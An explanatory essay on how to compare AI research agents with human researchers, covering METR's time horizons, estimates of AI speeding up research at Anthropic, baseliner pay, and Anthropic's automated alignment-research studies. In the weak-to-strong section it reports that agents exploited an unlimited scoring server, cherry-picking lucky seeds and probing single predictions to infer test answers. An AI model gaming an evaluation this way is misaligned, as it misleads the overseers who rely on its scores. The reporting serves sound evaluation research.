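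Some claims can be judged without knowing how many hours people spent or how often they failed. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe how, in August 2026, an unreleased Claude model proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where they should be if the hypothesis is true, up from the previous best of about 42% in 2020. The model generated over 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty helper agents. The proof advanced mathematics regardless of how long people had already spent on the problem. However, comparing it with the 42% record can't show whether the model was more efficient than mathematicians, because nobody knows how much work the earlier result took.

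Published work can also lag behind what people have already worked out. Before OpenAI announced its proof about the equations of fluid flow, two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had spent about a year on the same approach with the help of Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before the announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after word of their progress reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. Whoever is right, the published literature as it stood a month earlier would have been too weak a baseline, and the people who had moved beyond it were using AI themselves.

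A model's training data may also include the solution to the problem it is being tested on. *ResearchGym* selected papers that probably appeared after the leading models' training data had been collected, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on all five papers and their code. Kaggle competitions are more exposed, since winners often explain their solutions online. *ResearchGym*'s automated inspector checks each run's logs for tampering with the scoring or leaked test data, but an idea recalled from training can look just like a new one. A study can partly check for this by comparing the agent's results on problems published before and after its training. It could also ask the model to describe the missing method before work begins.

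### An agent that people designed

Some studies compare AI with a human-made tool instead of a human result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. It changes the search rules, memory and checks around the language model, but not the model itself. It tests new versions on a set of research tasks and keeps those that do better on data hidden from the agent.

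In eight days AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. People at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had developed the commercial agent used for comparison over two years, and it scored 0.749. On four outside benchmarks, including 22 MLE-bench competitions, the strongest agents from the search matched or beat the commercial one.

Every agent in the main test had the same dollar budget for each task, covering its tokens and the cost of running its code. That makes the test a sound comparison of two tools. It is much weaker evidence that eight days of automated research can replace two years of human work, for several reasons:

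- The commercial agent itself proposed the rewrites, so the search depended on the two years of human work it was compared with.
- The search started from a stripped-down version of an earlier agent that people had designed.
- The search always tested its agents with the same language model, Gemini 3 Flash, and could adapt to it. Weco's developers were building a product for general use.
- Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The agents that Srikanth and colleagues tested on the outside benchmarks came from the run that accepted seven.

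A closer comparison would give engineers the stripped-down agent, eight days and the same number of trials, and see how far they got.

### Researchers with AI tools

When baseliners are allowed to use AI, their scores rise as the AI improves. In a hypothetical example, a person attempts a task with and without the best current agent, and the agent also attempts it alone.

| | Score in 2024 | Score in 2026 |
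|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 50 | 50 |
| Agent alone | 10 | 80 |
| Person with the agent | 55 | 85 |

The agent has gone from 40 points behind the unaided person to 30 ahead, and from 45 points behind the assisted person to 5 behind. A study that measured only assisted people in 2026 could correctly report that researchers still outperform agents, even though the person now adds only 5 points to the agent's score.

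An agent can rarely clearly beat a researcher who has the same agent, because the researcher can simply submit the agent's work. The agent wins only if researchers make its work worse or add too little to justify their pay. Comparing agents with assisted researchers is therefore a good way to find out what the researchers still contribute, but it gives safety teams poor warning of how capable the agents have become.

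*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests work to which a person might still contribute a good deal. The AI system must build another AI agent for a business, for example to check supplier invoices against contracts or to produce slides. It first interviews a simulated customer, who reveals details only when asked. It then builds the agent, tests it and submits it for scoring on new data. The best result, 59.1%, came from Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Opus 5 scored only 65% on the benchmark's summary measure of how well it drew out the customer's requirements. An experienced consultant with the same tool might do better just by asking more questions.

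The choice of tool affects this comparison. In the benchmark's own software, Opus 5 scored 44.7% or 55.7%, depending on the settings. If the humans work in Claude Code, the agent should too, or part of the measured difference will come from the software.

### Counting only the attempts that succeed

Suppose that two people attempt each of these tasks with Claude Code and a soft limit of four hours, and that the organisers compare their scores with the average score of three successful builds by an agent. Leaving out the failed builds can decide the outcome. If the agent needs five attempts to produce three working builds, which score 60, 65 and 70, its average is 65, but this falls to 39 if the two broken builds count as zero. If the people average 55, the agent wins by 10 points when only successful builds count and loses by 16 when all five do.

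Leaving out broken builds is reasonable if the customer can immediately see that a build is broken and order another. The study should then count what the agent used on all five attempts. If a broken build looks fine until customers start using it, the 39 is closer to what the business would get. The same rule should apply to the human participants, including any who give up. A soft time limit favours whoever is allowed to overrun it, so the study should report the hours people actually worked.

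In *AppSci-Bench*, each model builds an agent three times, and the main score counts only the lowest of the three scores on each test item. A build that doesn't work scores zero on every item, so one failed build reduces the model's score on that task to zero, even if the other two were excellent. This rule suits a customer who will receive one build and can't check it. Using it to compare three agent builds with the work of two people would be unfair to the agents, because the worst of three attempts is usually worse than the worst of two.

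Leaving out failed attempts can also make people look faster than they are. METR's time horizons depend on how long skilled humans need for each task, which it usually estimates by averaging the times of successful attempts. Say that two people finish a task in two and four hours and a third gives up after six. The successful attempts average three hours, but it took 12 hours of work to get two solutions, or six hours each. The three-hour average understates how hard the task is for people, so a model that can do it deserves more credit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the models' time horizons by 28–47%. Their doubling time changes by less than 10%, since the correction affects old and new models alike.

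### The difficulty of keeping a group without AI

To measure how much AI tools help, a study needs people who work without them. This was still fairly easy to arrange in early 2025, when METR ran such a trial. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 programmers chose 246 tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2–39%).

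That result describes tools that are now long out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save time. Tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because they leave out the people and tasks that AI helps most.

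Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they were unwilling to do them without AI. One developer reported not submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Such choices can hide much of the benefit. Imagine ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining seven is only 14%.

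Even submitted tasks could produce unreliable data. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, or that they couldn't report their hours accurately because they did other things while an agent worked.

METR considered several other designs. Paying people more for a short, intensive session would make it easier to keep them from using AI. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from picking tasks to suit the condition, but even more of the keenest AI users would probably decline to take part. Giving everyone the same task would prevent them from choosing tasks at all.

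METR's November 2026 pilot had people work on a fixed task, a training script, and compared those using Fable 5 with a group using an older model, Opus 4.6, instead of a group without AI. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result about 1.8 times as fast. Volunteers will presumably accept an older model more readily than no AI. The study also counts only active human time, which excludes time people spend on other things while they wait for an agent.

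The 1.8 is a ratio of hours needed to reach one particular result, so it has the same limitation as TasteVal's compute multiplier. It doesn't show how much faster the script ran after eight hours with Fable 5. The ratio also comes from a single task, in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its main publications. Developers in the earlier trial said they had started taking on different kinds of work because agents were good at it, and a fixed task can't capture that change.

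Evaluators could chain such comparisons together, as statisticians chain yearly price changes into an index. If another trial found that people with Opus 4.6 were 1.5 times as fast as people with some older model, people with Fable 5 would be 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 times as fast as people with that older model. But the errors in each comparison also multiply, and the result gives the total effect of AI only if the chain starts with people who had no AI.

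### A laboratory before and after

Single-task trials can't show whether a whole laboratory is moving faster. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to assess this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, the staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

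The baseline is Anthropic's own past, which makes this a historical control. The outcome measured is growth in the company's benchmark index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
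| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have understated their ability, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Other companies also use AI in their research, so they are not an untreated control group. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that current models score near the top of many of the tests. Overall, it thinks the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

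The choice between 1.4 and 1.9 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubled rate of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that this estimate was too high, but also thought the overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

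In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Anthropic's public statement that it had not reached a factor of two gave readers too much confidence, because the estimate was so close to two and its interval so wide.

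### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A before-and-after comparison counts the effects of other changes as effects of AI. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably had an influence in late 2025.

If the total is 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the additional 0.9 is 0.72. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplied the laboratory's speed by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. A headline that AI has doubled the speed of research at Anthropic would therefore overstate even METR's estimate.

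Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the share due to AI is below 50%. He is concerned with the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it, because otherwise their extra ideas would wait in a queue. He uses a model in which

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45

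where labour includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and computing stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its experimental computing, progress becomes exactly twice as fast. AI by itself then provides 46% of the increase, and the rest depends on the additional machines.

Whether to credit AI with those machines depends on whether Anthropic would have bought them without it. If so, the comparison laboratory without AI should have them too, and AI's share is smaller. If Anthropic bought them only because AI had produced more ideas to test, one can reasonably count their effect as a result of AI. This distinction matters less to a regulator than the fact that both inputs were needed. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours rules that restrict computing for research.

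Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped, midway through the assessment, a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. The estimate of 80% is therefore the informed judgment of people with unusual access, which is stronger evidence than a company's own survey but much weaker than a controlled trial.

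The direction of the result seems more certain than its size. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. He also notes that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

### Claims that need people without AI

Whether baseliners should have AI tools depends on the claim.

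| Claim | Suitable comparator |
|---|---|
| The model makes better research decisions than people | Researchers who make those decisions without AI |
| AI tools make researchers faster | Similar researchers, randomly assigned to work without AI |
| A new model is a better assistant than the last one | Researchers randomly assigned to the last one |
| A laboratory can hand over a task to an agent | Its own researchers with the tools they use now |
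| People no longer add anything to the agent's work | Researchers working with that same agent |
| An agent has advanced the field | The best result known at the time, published or not |
| AI has sped up a whole laboratory | The laboratory's earlier rate of progress, adjusted for other changes |

TasteVal shows that a study can withhold AI from only part of the work. Its experts had an AI Coder but made their research decisions themselves. This is probably easier to enforce than a complete ban because it doesn't force people to write code by hand, and it still isolates the ability being studied.

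Some claims compare AI with researchers using the tools of a particular year. OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to its researchers as they worked in 2024, when they had AI assistants much weaker than today's. A comparison group with no AI, or with today's assistants, would not match that baseline. To reproduce it, a study would need the models of 2024, which their developers may have withdrawn, and people who remember how to work with them.

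Results from groups working without AI may also become harder to interpret. A programmer who has relied on agents for two years may code more slowly by hand than they did in 2023, and someone who entered the field later may never have learned to code without AI. An evaluator who expects to need an unaided baseline should therefore measure it soon and record each person's experience working with and without AI.

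## Which people count as experts, and how hard they try

Depending on the claim being tested, "human researchers" should mean typical people in a field, people qualified for the particular task, or the best person available. A laboratory deciding whether to hire a junior engineer or run an agent needs to know how a typical junior engineer would do. To support a headline about AI overtaking experts, evaluators need people who are expert in the task. To support a claim that nobody does it better, they need the strongest person they can find. The choice matters because research ability varies so much. In the NanoGPT speedrun, one of the 38 contributors set 18 of the 82 records.

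Recruiting strong researchers isn't enough, because they may score no better than weak ones if they are short of time, new to the software or indifferent to the result.

### An audit of 115 human baselines

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The baselines came from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that agents run on. The researchers found them lacking in rigour and documentation. In their view, existing methods are not good enough to support the many claims of "super-human" performance.

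Wei and colleagues' framework draws on earlier work on AI evaluation and on measurement theory, which deals with whether a test measures what it is supposed to. It recommends how to design, carry out and report a human baseline. They condensed these recommendations into a checklist and used it for their audit. Other evaluators can use it to plan a study.

Poor documentation can do as much harm as poor design. If evaluators report only that "human experts" took part, readers can't tell whether those experts were students, and so can't allow for that when they interpret the results.

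### Field, codebase and practice

A well-qualified researcher who specializes in training data may never have written a kernel, and would then be a beginner at a task that involves speeding one up. Evaluators can ask baseliners beforehand what similar work they have done, and report the scores of those with direct experience separately.

Familiarity with the code matters too. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mostly from contractors with little or no background on the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and thinks its figures probably overestimate how long experts would need in their normal jobs.

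Suppose a newcomer needs three hours to read the code and two hours to fix each fault, while an agent takes three hours in total to read the code and fix one fault. The agent is faster on a single fault, taking three hours to the newcomer's five. But if there are ten faults in the same code, the newcomer reads it once and finishes in 23 hours, while an agent that keeps no notes and starts afresh each time needs 30. A study that gives each person a single task therefore counts the time spent learning the code but not the time this saves on later tasks.

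Agents often get something like practice. Before METR measures a new model, its staff try the model on a small set of development tasks, choose the software it will run in and fix faults unrelated to its ability. A practice task does much the same for a person. Preparation in the subject is rarer, but TasteVal's experts had 4–16 hours of paid reading before they started.

### Pay and permission to give up

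How people are paid affects how hard they try. A flat fee rewards them for finishing quickly, whereas hourly pay gives them no reason to hurry. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) paid researchers $50 each for a set of predictions, about nine on average. The quickest person took 4.5 minutes per prediction and the slowest took 15. If each made nine predictions, the quickest earned about $74 an hour and the slowest about $22.

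The same team used a better payment scheme for the 16 students who checked its data. A student earned $5 for each item, lost $3 if another student found a mistake in it, and gained $3 for finding a mistake in someone else's. Over four rounds of checks, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. Some of that drop came from correcting the mistakes, so it doesn't show how much the bonuses helped.

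METR asks its baseliners to finish as quickly as possible, which is the right instruction for measuring time. To measure quality, evaluators should ask people for the best result they can produce and pay a bonus for it.

Pay also affects who takes part. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) believe that METR's pay cut changed the mix of developers in their second trial. The people most likely to leave are presumably those who can earn more elsewhere, and they are the most important participants to keep in a study of experts.

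A study also needs a rule for when baseliners may give up. If they receive full pay whatever happens, a bored one can stop after 20 minutes, and the evaluators will record a human failure. If they are paid only when they succeed, many will avoid the hard tasks, and those who accept them will be unusually confident. A reasonable compromise is to pay for time, add a bonus for good results, set a minimum time before anyone may stop, and ask people why they stopped. The agent needs a similar rule, since most models in PaperBench stopped before their time was up.

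### Two studies of research judgment

Wen and colleagues found that an AI system had better research judgment than experts. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, found the opposite. In both studies, people and models chose between two options, so guessing would get about half the answers right.

| | Wen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of two ideas performed better in tests? | Which of two plans should a project follow? |
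| People | 25 researchers, 68% of whom had published on their topic | 13 PhD students and postdocs, all new to the projects |
| Time per answer | 9.1 minutes on average | Not reported |
| Pay | $50 per person | Not reported |
| AI help for people | None reported | An AI assistant |
| Special training for the AI | 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas | None |
| Correct answers, people | 48.9% | 73.4% |
| Correct answers, best AI | 64.4% | 63.5% |

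In the first study, each question described two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most benchmarks in a set. The human baseline covered 45 pairs of ideas on five topics in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Five researchers judged each pair, and their majority vote counted as the human answer.

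Wen and colleagues describe their system's lead over the experts as large. The system answered 29 of 45 questions correctly, and the experts answered 22. With so few questions, though, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 50–78% for the system and 34–64% for the experts. They also calculated a "ceiling" for people by taking the best expert on each topic, which gave 27 correct answers (60%), two fewer than the system.

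That ceiling is not good evidence of skill, because Wen and colleagues picked the best experts after seeing their scores. If five people tossed coins to answer nine questions, the best of them would get 69% on average. The experts' agreement with each other is also weak evidence of skill. On average, they matched their own group's majority 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would do so 69% of the time. The system therefore beat people who were more or less guessing.

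People may be unable to judge an idea from a short description, but the experts also had little chance to prepare. The system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, further trained on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results, which raised its score on the full test set from 52% to 77%. Models without this training, including OpenAI's more advanced o3, did no better than chance. The system also searched for related papers and summarised their full text, while the experts could not have read several papers in nine minutes. In a test without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 53% with summaries of whole papers and 39% with abstracts alone.

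One rule put the system at a disadvantage. The system answered every question twice, with the two ideas in opposite orders, and any inconsistent pair of answers counted as wrong, while the people answered each question only once.

Whether nine minutes is a fair limit depends on how laboratories choose between ideas. If research managers sort proposals that quickly, the comparison reflects current practice. But a wrong choice can waste a lot of work. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea in a set of unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues also used, so it would be worth spending a day on the forecast. A better test of human ability would give experts a few hundred old pairs of ideas to learn from, a day to work and a bonus for accuracy.

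### Newcomers who beat the models

Sun and colleagues took their 248 test cases from 26 real projects in six fields, including robotics and biological imaging. Over about six months, AI agents ran the experiments, and senior researchers stepped in when they thought an agent was going wrong. Each case is based on one of these corrections. The participant can read the project files as they stood just before the correction, then chooses between the agent's plan and a plan based on the correction. The corrected plan counts as the right answer.

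In one case, a small language model had scored zero on 480 coding questions. The agent wanted to repeat the test with a larger model, relying on a note in the project files that ruled out a scoring fault. The senior researcher kept the small model. A later audit found that the scoring program had not extracted the answers from the model's text. Regrading found 70 correct answers.

The 13 newcomers got 182 of the 248 cases right (73.4%). GPT-6 Astra, the best of five models, scored 59.5% at medium reasoning effort and 63.5% at its best setting. The other four scored between 29% and 39% at medium effort, so they usually chose the agent's mistaken plan.

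The choice of cases favoured people in two ways. Every case comes from a moment when a human corrected an agent, so the benchmark leaves out the times when the agent was right. Sun and colleagues also collected 120 answers per case from the models and, with four exceptions, kept only cases where the answers varied enough. This removed the cases that the models always got right, as well as those they always got wrong.

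Such a filter can hide the models' overall performance. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 research decisions, models always get 700 right, always get 50 wrong, and get the other 250 right 60% of the time. People get 90% of the 700 right, half of the 50, and 73% of the 250. People lead by 13 points on the 250 mixed cases, but models lead by 85% to 84% over all 1,000 decisions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure accuracy on research decisions in general.

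The people also had an AI assistant to explain the files and the two plans. By default this was GPT-5.6 Terra, which scored only 29% when it made the choices itself at medium effort. The study is therefore good evidence that people can still add something to an AI's judgment on hard cases, but it doesn't show how well they would do without AI.

More background did not help the models. At medium effort, they averaged 56% when they saw only the two plans and 39% when they could also read the project files, which contained the original agent's mistaken explanations. The people always had the files, so it is unclear whether the files helped them or whether they did well despite the files.

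### Where METR's human times come from

Effort and expertise also affect METR's time horizons, because METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Its contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In March 2026, METR (2026) described a suite of about 230 tasks, some with measured human times and some with estimates.

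METR then has each model attempt the tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks and a third of eight-hour tasks. If all the human times were half what they should be, all the horizons would be too.

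When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would raise its human times by about 25%. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, but a company that pays by the hour would care more about the ordinary average.

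METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but this only partly justifies the exclusion. If someone's computer breaks after three hours, the attempt still shows that the task takes that person more than three hours. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who leave a study early, can use that information. It works less well for someone who misread the instructions and submitted a wrong answer after three hours, since that person might have finished the right task in two. Evaluators therefore need to record why each attempt failed.

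The amount of AI help people get also matters. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different set of machine-learning tasks, notes that METR allowed people to use language models on the RE-Bench tasks. Its own human times are a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI. People with AI help finish sooner, so the same model gets a shorter horizon under METR's approach. Two published horizons may therefore differ only because one assumes people had AI help and the other assumes they didn't.

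Estimates of how long a task takes humans are less reliable for longer tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that METR, where she works, more often has to guess the times for these tasks. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide partly because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. Kinniment and colleagues used a harder suite of tasks in November 2026, but Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times for that suite are estimates.

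Replacing all those estimates with measurements would cost $900,000 if three people each spent 30 hours on each of 100 tasks at $100 an hour. Timing a random ten of the tasks would cost $90,000 and show whether the estimates tend to be too high or too low. METR found that its estimates for the speedrun were too low.

### Errors that change the horizon but not the trend

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on November 29, 2026, covers errors in METR's human times besides the omission of failed attempts. METR had treated these times as exact. Allowing for random uncertainty in them widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because overestimates for some tasks partly cancel out underestimates for others.

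If all the human times are too long, or all too short, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the errors don't cancel and the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be as short as 5 hours or as long as 28, before counting any other uncertainty. Including failed attempts has a smaller effect, of 28–47%.

None of this changes the doubling time much. If the best horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year, it doubles three times, or once every four months. If the true figures are 2.3 times as high, the horizon rises from 2.3 to 18.4 hours, which is still three doublings.

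An error that grows with task length would affect the trend. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data from METR. If the people on the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those on the one-hour tasks, the eight-hour tasks should count as 16-hour tasks. The horizon would then have doubled four times in the year, or every three months, so METR's trend would be too slow.

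Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to check how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubles quickly in the first range, that doesn't necessarily mean ability is improving equally quickly.

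How human failures are treated can affect the trend much more if it changes the definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces METR's fixed 50% success threshold with the success rate of METR's own baseliners. A model's horizon is then the longest task on which it is more reliable than people. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

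Comparing models with real people, who also fail, is reasonable, but this method makes people look too unreliable if METR is right that many human failures had little to do with the tasks. The problem is probably worst on long tasks, which give people more time to lose interest or run into technical trouble. The 1.9-month figure is therefore much less certain than METR's own trend.

### Are the best researchers too scarce?

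Outside evaluators and universities have real difficulty recruiting the best researchers for tests, because these researchers are few and busy. A leading researcher who spends a week on a benchmark loses a week of research that may be worth more than any fee.

Cost is a weaker excuse for an AI company, which already employs expert researchers and often makes claims about replacing them. Even at $1,000 an hour, five researchers working 40 hours each would cost $200,000. That is a lot for a benchmark, but not for deciding how to organise a laboratory or whether a model has crossed a safety threshold.

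The scarcity of top experts also matters less when the agent loses. The PhD students and postdocs in Sun and colleagues' study beat every model on the selected cases, so showing that people could do better didn't require more experienced researchers. If the agent beats ordinary professionals, evaluators need to compare it with stronger people before they can claim that it beats the best.

A study can test a few leading researchers alongside a larger group of qualified people. Suppose 20 qualified people average 60 on ten tasks, and three leading researchers attempt four of those tasks and score 15 points higher than the group did on the same four. If the gap is similar on the other tasks, the leading researchers would average about 75 on all ten. But if such researchers typically differ from one another by 10 points, an estimate based on three of them could be off by about 11 points in either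 direction. An agent that scores 68 has beaten the qualified group, but it could be better or worse than leading researchers.

Evaluators also need to choose top experts by their ability at the task, since a strong reputation may not predict it. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had published 18.6 papers on average, and one had over 14,000 citations, yet as a group they did no better than chance. A short qualifying task would be a better guide, but it has to be separate from the main test, or evaluators will partly be selecting people who were lucky.

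If the best researchers aren't available, evaluators can make a narrower, less impressive claim. A study with baseliners like METR's could support "The agent outperformed professionals with about five years' experience who were new to the code", but not "AI outperforms human researchers".

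## How many attempts each side gets

Even an expert rarely gets a research idea to work on the first try. Researchers and agents both test an idea, study the result and change something. If the agent may do this 150 times and the expert only once, part of any difference between their scores comes from the extra attempts. Two studies that Anthropic published in 2026 have this problem to different degrees. Both report that agents beat human researchers at alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

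### Nine agents and two researchers

The April study concerns weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training data for a stronger one and makes many mistakes, and the task is to find a training method that lets the stronger model do better than its teacher. This is a small-scale version of a problem that people will face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The score is

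performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, models had to pick the better of two chat responses. For the human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best result recovered 0.23 of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, which could read each other's findings and copy each other's code. After five more days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 for tokens and computing, the agents' best method recovered 0.97.

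The agents had some human help. They could use the code for the researchers' methods, and each received a different, deliberately vague suggestion of where to start. Without those suggestions, they soon converged on similar ideas and recovered less than 0.69, a little under three times the human figure. The tasks also differed, since the researchers tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

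The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and each submission returned a score on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "a validation set", meaning data used to choose between versions of a method rather than to measure the final one. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many different random seeds (starting values), kept the luckiest version and used it to train the next. Agents also worked out some of the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

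Further tests gave mixed results. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When Anthropic tried a method on its production model Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 0.5 points, within the noise.

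According to the full report, the method that failed in production had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the test doesn't show whether the winning method, which recovered 0.97, would have worked. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* instead reported that the winning method had failed, and Anthropic's announcement also calls the tested method the most effective one. Wen and colleagues suspect that they questioned the production model too crudely to get a useful signal from it.

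Anthropic warns that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single objective score measures success. It also found that agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they work with, so their methods may not work with others.

### Thirty ideas without a second try

The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covers ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The task for each is to train a small open model to misbehave less. A method's score is the share of the safety gap it closes, combined over three to five benchmarks, with the untrained model at 0% and a perfect score at 100%. A method scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge,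 mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one H200, received its scores and posted the result for the other agents to build on. The agents made about 150 scored attempts per problem, and their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

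The human baseline consists of 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. All the researchers had worked on AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had published on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues turned each proposal into code and trained the model three times with different seeds. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas based on the results.

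The agents passed the best human idea on all seven problems, taking 6.4 hours on average (95% confidence interval 1.9–10.9). This average includes problems where the human ideas had scored zero. On the four problems where a human idea scored above zero, they took 8.6 hours on average.

The lack of a second try mattered even more because methods also had to pass a check on general abilities. The only human idea on power seeking closed 23% of the safety gap but failed the check, so its official score was zero. With another attempt, its author might have trained the model a little less and passed. An agent whose method failed could make that change and try again. All ten of the agents' winning methods lowered the measured ability to follow instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check reliably catches only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so many of these methods probably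 came close to the limit.

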